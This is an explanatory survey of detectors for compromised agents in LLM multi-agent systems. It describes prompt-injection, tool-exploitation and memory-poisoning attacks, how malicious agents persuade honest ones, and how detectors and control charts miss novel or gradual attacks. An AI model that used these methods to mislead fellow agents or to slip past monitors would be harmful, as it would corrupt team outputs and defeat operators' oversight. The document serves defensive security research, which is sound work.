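# Defending LLM multi-agent systems when attacks evolve and normal behaviour drifts

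## What is being defended, and what changes over time?

An LLM multi-agent system is a team of software agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), that exchange messages and may share tools or a memory to do a task. Developers build them for software engineering, scientific workflows and medical decision support. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of these systems, counts a system as multi-agent only if it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another, though one model may run all of them.

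Agents correct each other through messages, and an attacker who controls one agent can use the same messages to influence the rest. Operators can add a detector, a separate program that processes the messages and flags agents that look compromised. They typically train it once, before launch, on the attacks known at the time and a sample of the agents' honest behaviour. After launch, attackers change their methods, while honest agents receive new tools and new kinds of task and work with new agents. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls these two changes together dual non-stationarity.

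### Five agents and a vote

Suppose five agents, A1 to A5, must answer a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B. Teams of agents often settle such questions by debate. *MiniRep* (2026), a paper on weighting agents by their reputation, splits a debate into three phases: every agent proposes an answer, the agents read one another's answers and may revise their own, and a rule turns the final answers into one output. The simplest rule is a majority vote with equal weights.

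Now suppose an attacker controls A3, which argues for D. A3's vote alone doesn't change the output, because B still wins by four to one. A3 has to persuade two of the four honest agents to switch to D. If A4 reads A3's argument and writes that perhaps D is correct, the count becomes three to two, and D wins if one more agent switches.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their system with this case, which uses a question from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. They write that the undefended team ended on D, but the messages they print show three agents for B and two for D, so a plain majority vote would have returned B. The case shows how influence spreads from one agent to another, but not a successful takeover.

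How often persuasion succeeds varies widely between experiments. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one malicious agent to persuade three honest ones, and the accuracy of the honest agents' majority vote on a harder version of MMLU fell from 69% to 25%. Their honest agents ran on a fairly small model, and smaller models are easier to mislead. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at most 4 billion parameters followed wrong peers in 27.8% of cases, compared with 7.1% for models with 27 billion or more. Recent commercial models can still be swayed in other settings. In *Under the Influence* (2026), a malicious adviser cut agents' task performance by 40.6% on average.

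Other results point the other way. *MADBench* (2026), a benchmark for debate security, put three colluding agents in a team of five, which gave the attackers a majority. They succeeded 28.30% of the time. Honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one in at most 3.26% of cases, so the attacks succeeded mostly through the attackers' own answers. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that misinforming one of three agents changed voting accuracy on one question set by only 0.010, well within the margin of error, while misinforming all three lowered it by 0.133.

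The harm a malicious agent can do probably depends largely on whether an honest agent can check the answer alone. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), each honest agent held only some of the facts of a news story and relied on the others for the rest. One malicious agent led 37.4% of the honest agents to repeat its misinformation, which appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs. The team's structure also matters. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) measured a performance loss of 5.5% in teams with a hierarchy, and of 10.5% and 23.7% in two other arrangements. A single compromised agent is therefore dangerous, but a rate of infection measured in one team can't be assumed to hold in another.

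### Three attack routes

Yang and colleagues list four positions from which an attacker can start: outside content or services, an ordinary user account, one or more member agents, and shared infrastructure such as the message router. Most experiments on detectors start with a compromised member agent and use three methods to compromise it. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) set up versions of all three that later work has reused.

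*Prompt injection* puts an attacker's instructions into text that the model treats as instructions. Researchers at the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), they first called it "command injection", after the older trick of entering database commands in a web form. Wang and colleagues let the attacker control one agent's system prompt, the standing instructions the agent receives before any task. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the common-sense set CSQA, the attacker uses this prompt to give the agent an answer and instruct it to persuade the other agents with reasons, without mentioning where the answer came from. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the attacker simply contradicts the other agents' answers.

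*Tool exploitation* works through the external programs that agents call, such as email or web search. A tool returns a result containing a hidden instruction, the compromised agent extracts the instruction, and the other agents receive it as a message from a fellow agent. The test cases come from the InjecAgent dataset. Zhang and colleagues also describe a variant in which the compromised agent adds a hidden parameter to its own tool calls while completing the visible task normally.

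*Memory poisoning* plants false content in what an agent remembers or looks up. Wang and colleagues, following an earlier attack named PoisonRAG, insert erroneous passages into one agent's context and tell it to answer from them and convince the other agents. The agent's messages are hard to tell from honest ones because it argues from false material without being told to deceive anyone. A poisoned memory can also outlast the task in which the attacker wrote it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that letting agents write to and read from memory freely helps them with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings, and that defences against prompt injection only partly cover these attacks.

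### How a detector scores an agent

Wang and colleagues represent the team as a communication graph, in which each agent is a node and each channel for messages from one agent to another is an edge. A small language model converts the text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. The node for A4 stores an embedding of what A4 has written so far, and the edge from A3 to A4 stores an embedding of the messages A3 has sent to A4.

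A graph neural network then updates each node's numbers several times, mixing in those of the neighbours that send it messages. After the last update, A4's numbers reflect A4's own words and also the company it keeps. Call the result $h_i$ for agent $i$. A learned function $f$ turns it into a single number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p_i = \sigma(f(h_i)).$$

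$p_i$ is the estimated probability that agent $i$ is under attack. Training on conversations in which researchers have marked the attackers adjusts the network until $p_i$ is high for those agents and low for the rest.

The operator flags every agent whose score exceeds a threshold. G-Safeguard then cuts the flagged agent's outgoing messages. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead separates attackers from *infected* agents, which are honest agents, such as A4, that began with a right answer and then adopted the attacker's. It replaces the attackers and rewrites the infected agents' replies.

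Lowering a detector's threshold reduces missed attacks but can flag more honest agents. In the five-agent case, INFA-GUARD gave A3 a score of 0.12 against a threshold of 0.5 and missed the attack. A threshold of 0.1 would have caught A3, but would also have flagged every honest agent that scored above 0.1. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest agents that a detector wrongly flags. Zhang and colleagues also report a novel detection rate, the share of attacks from categories held out of training that the detector identifies. When they removed the component of OpenEvoShield that recognises unknown attacks, the FPR in the last phase of their test fell from 4.8% to 3.5%, but the novel detection rate dropped from 61.8% to zero.

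Even an FPR of 4.8% can make most alarms false, because honest agents usually far outnumber compromised ones. Suppose a detector with those rates inspects 1,000 agents, ten of them compromised by a new kind of attack. It catches about six of the ten and also flags about 48 honest agents, so roughly eight in nine alarms are false.

### What the published measures count

Two further measures recur in this literature. Wang and colleagues, and later Zhou and colleagues, define *attack success rate* (ASR) as the share of *agents* that behave maliciously or answer incorrectly, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. *Defence success rate* (MDSR) describes the team as a whole. For prompt injection and memory poisoning, it is the accuracy of the majority vote, and for tool attacks, it is the share of cases in which most agents resist.

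When A3 and A4 both answer D, two of the five agents are wrong and the ASR is 40%, but the team still votes for B, so the defence counts as successful. If one more agent switches to D, the ASR rises only to 60%, but the team fails. The ASR and the team's result can therefore change by very different amounts.

ASR also includes plain mistakes, so only the rise in ASR after agents start exchanging messages can be due to persuasion. In one of Wang and colleagues' set-ups, a randomly connected team running on the model DeepSeek-V3, ASR on CSQA rose from 23.75% before any messages to 76.25% after three exchanges.

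Those exchanges are *message rounds*, in which each agent reads what its neighbours have written and replies, all within a single task. "ASR@3" is the ASR after three message rounds. For an undefended team running on GPT-4o-mini, Zhou and colleagues report an ASR on CSQA of 36.0% after one message round, 50.2% after two and 59.3% after three, while the accuracy of the vote falls from 65.3% to 41.7%. A *deployment round* is one step in the operation of the whole system, after which the operator may update the detector. Zhang and colleagues run their test over 100 deployment rounds and measure ASR after three message rounds. An infection spreads from A3 to A4 over message rounds, while dual non-stationarity occurs over deployment rounds.

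### Two distributions that move

Let $t$ number the deployment rounds, with $t = 0$ at launch. In each round the team produces a communication graph. Graphs from attacked teams follow some probability distribution $P_{\text{att}}^{(t)}$, and graphs from teams that nobody has attacked follow another, $P_{\text{norm}}^{(t)}$. Zhang and colleagues assume that each distribution differs between any two rounds. A weaker condition is enough to cause trouble for a detector fitted at launch:

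$$P_{\text{att}}^{(t)} \neq P_{\text{att}}^{(0)} \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{norm}}^{(t)} \neq P_{\text{norm}}^{(0)}.$$

The first inequality represents attack evolution, and the second represents benign drift. Benign drift is not in itself a security failure. Yang and colleagues count a change in behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a stated property the system is supposed to protect.

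In live operation the graphs arrive without labels. If $\rho_t$ is the share of attacked graphs in round $t$, the detector's input follows the mixture

$$P^{(t)} = \rho_t\, P_{\text{att}}^{(t)} + (1-\rho_t)\, P_{\text{norm}}^{(t)}.$$

An operator can see that the mixture of normal and attack behaviour has changed, but cannot tell from the mixture alone whether attackers changed their method, honest agents changed their habits, or the old attacks became more frequent.

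Suppose the operator of the five-agent team gives the honest agents a tool for querying a database. Their messages fill up with table names and query results, and the embeddings are far from anything in the launch data. Now suppose the attacker rewords the injection. In the case from Zhang and colleagues, A3's new trigger phrase appeals to "updated guidelines", and its cosine similarity to every trigger phrase in the training data is below 0.31. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.) For a program that compares embeddings with old examples, both the harmless change and the hostile one produce unfamiliar text.

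A detector that looks for resemblance to known attacks will pass the new injection along with the new tool, which is how A3 came to score 0.12. One that looks for distance from known honest behaviour may make the opposite mistake and flag the tool along with the injection. Zhang and colleagues also describe a case in which both kinds of change happen at once. At deployment round 55, the honest agents receive two new tools, and an attacker starts flooding the shared memory with misleading entries. Within one round, the system's indicator of change in normal behaviour jumps from 0.07 to 0.34, and its indicator of change in attacks jumps from 0.09 to 0.31. The indicators use different formulas, so their sizes are not comparable.

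OpenEvoShield, which Zhang and colleagues designed for this situation, has four parts. A *rate controller* estimates how much attacks and normal behaviour have each changed and sets a separate learning speed for each, by default ten times faster for attacks. A *normal-boundary updater* uses the slow speed to shift the region of behaviour that counts as normal, so that it can come to include honest agents with new tools. An *attack-side updater* uses the fast speed to retrain a group of three small classifiers on recent attacks, with a penalty for changing whatever mattered most for recognising earlier ones. An *open-world detector* combines evidence about single agents, small groups and the whole team, and can label a pattern "unknown" when it fits none of the attacks in its training data.

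## Why does a detector that worked at launch get worse?

A trained detector doesn't wear out. Unless someone retrains it, its parameters and its threshold are the same a year after launch as on the first day, and it gives the same conversation the same score. Its error rates change because the conversations change. Let $s(x)$ be the score the detector gives to an agent $x$, and let $\tau$ be the threshold above which it raises an alarm. In deployment round $t$, the share of attackers it misses and the share of honest agents it flags are

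$$\text{missed}_t = \Pr\big(s(x) \le \tau \mid x \text{ compromised in round } t\big), \qquad \text{FPR}_t = \Pr\big(s(x) > \tau \mid x \text{ honest in round } t\big).$$

Developers train a *closed-set detector* only once, before launch, so $s$ and $\tau$ stay fixed while the agents on the right of each bar change. How quickly the errors grow depends on what $s$ learned to respond to, which differs a good deal among published detectors.

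### Detectors trained on labelled attacks

G-Safeguard is the plainest case. To train it, Wang and colleagues combined test questions with communication graphs of varying density, from sparse ones to ones in which every agent can message every other. For the prompt attacks they sampled 800 combinations, gave some agents the role of attacker and recorded the conversations. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini. With $y_i = 1$ for an attacker and $y_i = 0$ for an honest agent, training reduces the cross-entropy

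$$-\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big],$$

which is small when $p_i$ is close to $y_i$. An attack that isn't in the training data contributes nothing to this sum. The network has no reason to give it a high score, except where it happens to resemble an attack that is.

Some changes after launch, such as adding agents, do little harm to a detector. G-Safeguard's network applies the same calculation to every node, however many there are, so a larger team doesn't require a new detector. Wang and colleagues trained it on teams of eight agents and applied it unchanged to teams of 20 to 80. In the team of 65, the attack success rate after three message rounds was 11.54% with the defence and 50.77% without it.

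A change in the agents' underlying model is riskier. On question answering, the detector trained on GPT-4o-mini conversations carried over well: in a star-shaped team running on DeepSeek-V3, it lowered ASR on CSQA from 74.37% to 29.06%. On tool attacks, the result depended on the model. For GPT-4o-mini agents the defence cut ASR from between 26% and 48% to about 3–4%. For agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks succeeded *more* often with the defence than without it, in all four arrangements of the team:

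| Arrangement of the team | ASR without defence | ASR with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 20.83% | 29.16% |
| Tree | 25.86% | 29.31% |
| Star | 16.67% | 25.00% |
| Random | 17.50% | 24.16% |

Wang and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The percentages are consistent with samples of roughly 120 agents per arrangement, so any one difference could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for four in the same direction. Perhaps the detector cut off honest agents whose messages would have helped the others resist. Whatever the cause, an operator who upgrades the agents' model can't assume that the old detector still helps.

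INFA-GUARD uses more detailed labels and builds in more assumptions. For each agent, Zhou and colleagues feed the network an embedding of the latest reply, the difference from the previous reply and the average over all message rounds so far. When A4 in the five-agent example switches from B to D, the difference from its previous reply increases sharply. The network then estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker ($P_{\text{atk}}$) and the probability that it is infected ($P_{\text{inf}}$). It has separate branches for early and late message rounds because an infection looks different as it progresses.

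Training also includes a penalty based on the shape of the team:

$$P_{i,\text{inf}}\,\big(1-\max_{j} P_{j,\text{atk}}\big)^2\big(1-\max_{j} P_{j,\text{inf}}\big)^2,$$

where $j$ runs over the neighbours of agent $i$. The penalty is large only when the network calls an agent infected although none of its neighbours looks suspicious. A similar rule applies while the system is running. If a supposedly infected agent has no suspicious neighbour, is more than two links from any suspected attacker and shows no clear rise in its infection probability, the system clears it. Otherwise the system concludes that it has overlooked someone and labels the most suspicious neighbour.

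Dealing with infected agents separately seems worthwhile. When Zhou and colleagues treated only the attackers, ASR after three message rounds was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than when they treated both attackers and infected agents. But the neighbour rule assumes that an error can reach an honest agent only through a message from another agent. Errors can also come from a shared memory entry, which can mislead two agents that never exchange a message, or from an honest agent's own faulty reasoning, even without an attacker. If attackers move from messages to shared memory, as in the case at deployment round 55, the rule could clear an infected agent or flag an honest neighbour.

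A false alarm also harms the team, because INFA-GUARD replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it rates most trustworthy, including that agent's model, role, memory and tools. If the only agent with database access triggers the alarm because its messages look strange, the team loses that access. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on synthetic training data and correct labels, which may be scarce elsewhere. They suggest that later versions could train partly on the detector's own predictions.

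### Refitting during the task

GUARDIAN avoids attack labels. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, who are not the group behind INFA-GUARD, represent a conversation as a graph that extends through time. A4 in the first message round and A4 in the second are separate nodes, and the edges run from each round to the next. A network compresses the agents' replies and connections into a smaller representation, then tries to reconstruct the originals from it. Training minimises the reconstruction error

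$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stru}},$$

together with a term that rewards compression. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$ measures how badly the network reproduces what the agents wrote, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{stru}}$ how badly it reproduces who sent messages to whom, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. A compressed representation has room for common patterns but not for every oddity, so an unusual agent should have a large error. After each message round the system removes the agent with the highest score, and the network trains further on what remains.

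GUARDIAN keeps learning during each task, so it is not strictly a closed-set detector. A habit that all the agents have picked up since launch can become part of what it treats as normal. But it still relies on the premise that the agent its network reconstructs worst is the one to remove. That premise holds up well in one worked example on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The system removes a malicious agent after the first round and a mistaken one after the second, and the remaining two agree on the correct answer. In a team of four honest agents, the same procedure would remove whichever wrote most unusually.

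Zhou, Wang and Yang report how often the agents GUARDIAN removed were actually at fault, giving more weight to early rounds. When the attack targeted an agent, this figure ranged from 72.31% on a set of biographies to 92.63% on a fact-checking set. With the same weighting, about 7% to 28% of removals were of agents that weren't at fault. All of their scenarios involve injected errors or models that make things up, so the results don't show how many good agents GUARDIAN would remove from a healthy team.

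Considering earlier message rounds also doesn't always help. When teams of seven agents worked on MATH with no attacker but with errors spreading among them, the full system answered 45.5% of questions correctly, while a simpler version that considered only the current round answered 53.2% correctly.

### The same detectors in another laboratory

In *PropGuard*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran all three detectors against the same attacks, again with GPT-4o-mini agents, and got noticeably different results from those of Zhou and colleagues. With INFA-GUARD, tool attacks in randomly connected teams had an ASR of 17.7%, compared with 2.1% in the original test. On CSQA, G-Safeguard did slightly better than INFA-GUARD (27.3% against 28.7%), whereas Zhou and colleagues had found INFA-GUARD better (23.3% against 31.7%). Tool attacks on undefended teams had an ASR of 48.3% in the newer test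 and 67.5% in the older one. The two set-ups evidently weren't identical, even though the model, dataset and graph type have the same names in both.

How well a defence works also seems to depend on the task. On GSM8K's school maths problems, Zhou and colleagues found that G-Safeguard and INFA-GUARD each cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 18.0% to 6.7%. On the harder MATH problems, Yan and colleagues found that G-Safeguard lowered ASR by only 0.7 to 4.3 percentage points, while INFA-GUARD's effect ranged from lowering it by 5 points to raising it by 3.4. Part of the remaining ASR is ordinary error, since agents get hard problems wrong even without an attacker, and cutting messages doesn't fix that.

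Yan and colleagues argue that existing graph defences depend on detectors specific to a task or to a team structure. Their results fit that explanation but don't isolate it as the cause, and they were comparing rival defences with their own system, PropGuard. PropGuard also learns from simulated attacks whose spread its developers know in advance. The safest conclusion is that a detector's published score applies to the set-up in which it was measured. Modest differences in the set-up, much smaller than those a year of deployment might bring, can shift the score by more than ten points.

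### Training without attacks

If dependence on known attacks is the trouble, the obvious remedy is to train without any. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, used only conversations from teams that nobody had attacked. For each agent, BlindGuard joins an embedding of its reply to the average for its neighbours and the average for the whole team, and a small network turns the result into a representation $z_i$. The training data contain no attackers, so Miao and colleagues make substitutes by disturbing the embeddings of some honest agents:

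$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \alpha\,\lVert x_i\rVert\,\frac{\epsilon_i}{\lVert \epsilon_i\rVert}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the original embedding, $\epsilon_i$ is a random vector that supplies a direction, and $\alpha$ (a different quantity from GUARDIAN's) sets the size of the disturbance. Training draws the representations of undisturbed agents together and pushes the disturbed ones away from them. In use, the score of agent $i$ in a team of $N$ is

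$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{sim}(z_i, z_j),$$

where sim is cosine similarity. The agent least like its colleagues gets the highest score.

To test this approach on a new attack, Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and then tested both systems on memory poisoning. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacker scores higher than a randomly chosen honest agent, so guessing gives 50%. The first column below comes from their main experiment, in which G-Safeguard was trained on labelled examples of the attack it was tested on.

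| Arrangement of the team | G-Safeguard, attack known | G-Safeguard, attack new | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 94.67% | 59.56% | 73.33% |
| Tree | 93.78% | 60.44% | 78.67% |
| Star | 96.44% | 64.00% | 75.56% |
| Random | 95.56% | 60.44% | 78.22% |

G-Safeguard loses 32 to 35 points when the attack type is new, and does little better than guessing. This is probably the clearest measurement of how evolving attacks affect a supervised detector in a team of agents. BlindGuard does much better on the new attack. In tree-shaped teams, the attack success rate was 8.0% with BlindGuard and 16.7% with G-Safeguard, although in randomly connected teams it was 13.33% with both.

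Training without labels makes a detector worse at catching attacks that the operator already knows. On prompt injection with CSQA questions, BlindGuard's AUC was between 74.67% and 85.78%, while G-Safeguard's was at least 99.11%. An operator who expects mostly familiar attacks would do better with a detector trained on labels.

Miao and colleagues also tested BlindGuard without its trained network, applying the same odd-one-out score directly to ready-made text embeddings. On memory attacks, AUC was still between 71.44% and 74.67%, about one to five points below the full system. Most of BlindGuard's ability to spot the unfamiliar attack therefore came from comparing agents with one another inside the same conversation, which requires no training on the team.

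Comparing agents with one another adapts to some benign drift without any update. If all five agents receive a database tool on the same day and start quoting table names, they may still resemble one another. If only A2 receives it, A2 looks like an outlier. Miao and colleagues report that honest agents also looked like outliers, and could set off a false alarm, when they introduced their own rule of thumb or laid out a calculation in an unusual format. Some malicious agents escaped detection because they stayed on the subject and added plausible reservations.

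BlindGuard is not trained on known attacks, but it still relies on a fixed picture of normal behaviour, learned from honest conversations recorded before launch. The size of the artificial disturbance, $\alpha$, is a guess about how far an attacker will stray from those conversations. On prompt injection, AUC was 75.1% with the chosen value of 0.8, but 52.4% with a value of 0.03 and 62.7% with a value of 10. BlindGuard also assumes that malicious text differs from the team's ordinary text. This assumption held in one simple test, in which attackers tried to imitate honest reasoning and AUC stayed between 76.00% and 83.56%. A more careful imitation might evade detection more often, and Miao and colleagues leave defences against it to future work.

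In the tests, BlindGuard also relied on knowing how many agents were compromised, which a real operator wouldn't know. Every attacked team had exactly three compromised agents, and BlindGuard flagged the three agents with the highest scores, so each attacker it missed meant an honest agent was flagged instead. When an ordinary threshold replaced the fixed number, the attack success rate for memory attacks in randomly connected teams rose from 8.67% to 15.00%, though the threshold did slightly better in some other settings.

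For teams without attackers, Miao and colleagues report the accuracy of the team's answers, which hardly changed when they added the defence. But accuracy is a poor measure of false alarms. On one of the two question sets, undefended teams were right every time, and a team like that can lose the messages of several honest agents and still vote for the right answer. An operator whose agents each do a different job would notice the loss much sooner.

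### Attackers who keep trying

In all of these experiments, the researchers choose the attacks in advance. A real attacker can watch what happens and try something else. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. The attacker gets up to 15 attempts and changes its approach after reading the defender's earlier responses. The defender has no memory of earlier attempts. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeed on the first attempt, and between 8.3% and 19.0% succeed within 15 attempts.

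The scenarios, models and scoring are the same in both counts, so the later attempts account for the whole difference. The attacker may have gained from adapting, from simply trying more times, or from both. An attacker that learned nothing and had a 1% chance of success on each of 15 independent attempts would still succeed at least once in about 14% of cases, because $1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 0.14$. These rates alone can't separate learning from persistence, but comparing them with the results of 15 attacks prepared beforehand would. Either way, a test that allows one attempt badly underestimates what a persistent attacker achieves.

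The attacks also differed in content from those in existing benchmarks. Their cosine similarity was only 0.02 to 0.14, so a detector trained to recognise the benchmark attacks would have found little to match. Jain and colleagues used three attacking models, which together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. A training list from a single attacking model will therefore probably have large gaps.

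When an operator replaces one model with another, the average risk can stay the same while the weak point moves to a scenario where the detector has never had to catch attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were about equally resistant overall, with attacks succeeding 8.3% and 11.1% of the time. In one scenario, however, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. Nine pairings of attacker and defender produced 945 transcripts, which works out at 15 for each defender in each scenario, so the 60% presumably represents nine successes. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 36% to 80% for Opus and 1% to 30% for GPT-5.4, but they don't overlap.

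The benchmark measures how well single models resist attack. It includes no communication graph and no separate detector, so its percentages aren't estimates of how much worse G-Safeguard or BlindGuard would get. They do show how much attacks can change within one session, long before an operator would consider retraining.

### Why honest agents change

Operators cause much of the benign drift themselves. Besides adding tools, they add agents, which changes which agents exchange messages and shifts the neighbourhood averages that graph detectors rely on. They also introduce new types of task, which change the length and structure of replies. Moving to a newer version of the underlying model can change the style of all the agents at once, and a company that hosts a model may update it without the operator asking.

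Memory changes behaviour more gradually. Agents that store notes from earlier tasks consult them in later ones, so their behaviour can drift even though nobody has altered the system. Each note may be correct and each change small, but after some months the agents may handle a routine request quite differently from how they did in the launch sample.

Few studies have measured this process on real agents. The tests of G-Safeguard on five different models come close to measuring the effect of a model upgrade, but they compare separate teams at one time rather than following one team over time. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems*, offer a way to track agents whose inner workings the operator can't see. They query the agents at different times, convert the answers into embeddings, and use these to place every agent, at every time, in a common space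 where a change in behaviour appears as movement. Statistical tests then indicate whether an agent or a group has moved further than chance would explain.

Bridgeford and Helm study the tests mainly in simulations, with artificial personas that change over time. They also report a natural experiment in which the changes they detected coincided with a real outside event. These results make the method promising, but they don't yet show how fast deployed agents typically drift.

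The most specific numbers on the subject come from Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, and they describe simulated workflows, not agents in operation. Rath modelled 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance monitoring, and scored each with an Agent Stability Index (ASI):

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,C + 0.25\,T + 0.25\,I + 0.20\,B.$$

Each letter is the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. $C$ covers how consistent responses are, including whether similar inputs still get similar answers. $T$ covers which tools the agents use, in what order and with what settings. $I$ covers coordination, such as how often the agents agree and how many messages they need to hand over a task. $B$ covers reply length, new kinds of error and how often a human has to step in. The first 20 interactions of a workflow are the baseline, and the index then covers a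 moving window of 50 interactions.

In the simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and half of the workflows reached that point between 52 and 114 interactions. These figures are hard to interpret because Rath uses two definitions of drift. The reported onset is when the index falls below 0.85, but the rule in the method section is that the index must stay below 0.75 for three windows in a row, which would give a later onset.

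The index also overlaps with the harm it is meant to predict. Workflows with a low index needed 0.98 human interventions per task, compared with 0.31 for stable ones, but the rate of human intervention is one of the twelve measures in the index. Rath calls response consistency the most resilient of the four groups and behavioural boundaries the fastest to degrade, but their declines were nearly the same, at 45% and 46%.

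Rath defines agent drift as a *deterioration* in behaviour, whereas benign drift includes improvements. $T$ falls when an agent starts to use a better tool, as it does when an agent starts to use the wrong one. The twelve measures are sensible things for an operator to record, but they are a poor basis for predicting that a real team will drift after 73 interactions. None of these studies followed a working team for months and recorded the false alarms of a detector that nobody updated.

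### How the two changes combine

Facing both changes is worse than facing either alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose honest agents' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and attackers' scores follow one with a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of honest agents and misses about 9% of attackers. If attackers improve until their mean score falls to 2, the detector misses 36% of them, while false alarms stay at 5%. If honest agents also drift until their mean score rises to 0.5, false alarms rise to 13%.

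The operator raises the threshold to 2.14 to reduce false alarms. That brings the false positive rate back to 5%, but the detector now misses 56% of attackers. No threshold can restore the detector's original performance once the two curves have moved closer together.

Real teams are more complicated because a compromised agent works among honest ones. Graph detectors score an agent partly by its neighbours' messages, so a change in the honest agents' behaviour can raise or lower an attacker's score even when the attacker has changed nothing. The table assumes that nobody retrains the detector.

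| | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attack evolution | Increase when new attacks resemble neither the known ones nor anything else the detector treats as suspicious. | Stay the same at a fixed threshold. Increase if the operator lowers the threshold, or if the detector always flags a set number of agents and picks the wrong ones. |
| Benign drift | Can go either way, because honest neighbours affect an attacker's score. Increase if the operator raises the threshold to silence false alarms. | Increase when the detector treats unfamiliar behaviour as suspicious. A detector that matches known attacks suffers less, unless the new behaviour happens to resemble one. |

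## Can a monitor tell an attack from legitimate change?

When a detector becomes unreliable, its operator needs to know whether the attackers or the honest agents have changed. The control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories and described in a 1931 book, is one of the oldest tools for noticing change. An inspector repeatedly measures the same thing, such as the weight of a product, and investigates when a measurement falls outside its usual range. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) applied the idea to teams of agents in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*. They found that a chart that adapts to legitimate learning can also adapt to an attack that builds up slowly.

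### One reading for the whole team

A control chart needs a single number for the state of the team at each time step. Helm and colleagues start with Bridgeford and Helm's method, which uses agents' answers to give each agent a position in a common space at each time step. They then compare the team's positions at each time step with its positions at every other, and reduce the result to one number per time step, the reading $S_t$. Two readings are close when the team as a whole answered in similar ways at those two times.

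The operator picks a set of earlier readings, the *reference window*, and calculates their mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$. The chart raises an alarm when $S_t$ lies outside the limits

$$\hat\mu \pm k\hat\sigma,$$

where $k$ sets the sensitivity. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, $k=3$ produces a false alarm about 0.3% of the time, and $k=2$ about 5% of the time.

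A *fixed window* contains the readings from an initial period and never changes. A *sliding window* contains the latest $w$ readings, so each new reading replaces the oldest.

### Learning agents set off a fixed chart

Helm and colleagues tested both windows on a simulated team of five agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents had to answer 50 questions. Forty had fixed answers, and the other ten had answers that changed from time to time, as the answer to a question about the weather would. Each agent started with a different part of the answers in its memory and could learn the rest only from the others. At every step, each agent chose another agent at random and asked it five questions.

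In this team, agents that kept the first answer they received stopped learning and soon settled into a constant pattern. They would have been easy to monitor, but their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance. Agents whose memory favoured recent entries did much better on those questions, and their readings kept changing.

The fixed chart repeatedly raised false alarms as the agents learned. Helm and colleagues set its limits using steps 100 to 300, and the readings then drifted below the lower limit although nobody had attacked the team. With a sliding window of 200 steps, the readings stayed mostly inside the limits.

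The researchers then made one agent malicious partway through, so that it answered the other agents with a planted phrase instead of the answer in its memory. When the change was abrupt, the readings jumped and crossed the limits several times in a row, even at $k=3$. When the change was gradual, the sliding limits moved with the readings, and the chart mostly raised no alarm. The gradual attack also did more lasting damage. The honest agents' accuracy declined slowly and settled at a lower level, whereas it partly recovered after the abrupt attack.

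Helm and colleagues ran each condition 100 times to measure how often alarms occur, replacing the language model with a simple rule to save money. Gradual attacks caused fewer alarms than faster ones at every sensitivity setting. At $k=5$ they were nearly indistinguishable from no attack, but that setting is so insensitive that a chart also misses much else.

Simulations with up to 100,000 agents gave mixed results on whether an attack raises more alarms. In some, a very small minority of malicious agents spread the planted phrase to more than half of the honest ones with no more alarms than in matching runs without an attacker. In others, which used a smaller pool of questions, the phrase reached every honest agent, but in networks of 1,000 agents or more, alarms were 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent as in clean runs. Researchers can measure such an increase by comparing 30 attacked runs with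 30 clean ones, but an operator has only one run and no clean copy to compare it with.

The simulated agents were also unusually easy to mislead, because they were instructed to return the stored answer and had little chance to reject an implausible one. Helm and colleagues also calculated each reading from the whole history, including later steps. A live monitor would have to set its scale from an early reference period, and an attacker already active then could distort all later measurements.

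The chart doesn't show which agent caused an alarm. An operator could run a separate chart for each agent, but more charts would raise more false alarms. With 100 independent charts at $k=3$, at least one would raise a false alarm in about 24% of time steps.

### How a sliding window absorbs a shift

Suppose the readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and then jump by an amount $\delta$ and stay there. Let $p$ be the share of the window that comes from after the jump. The window's mean is then $p\delta$. Its standard deviation also grows, because the window now mixes readings from two different levels:

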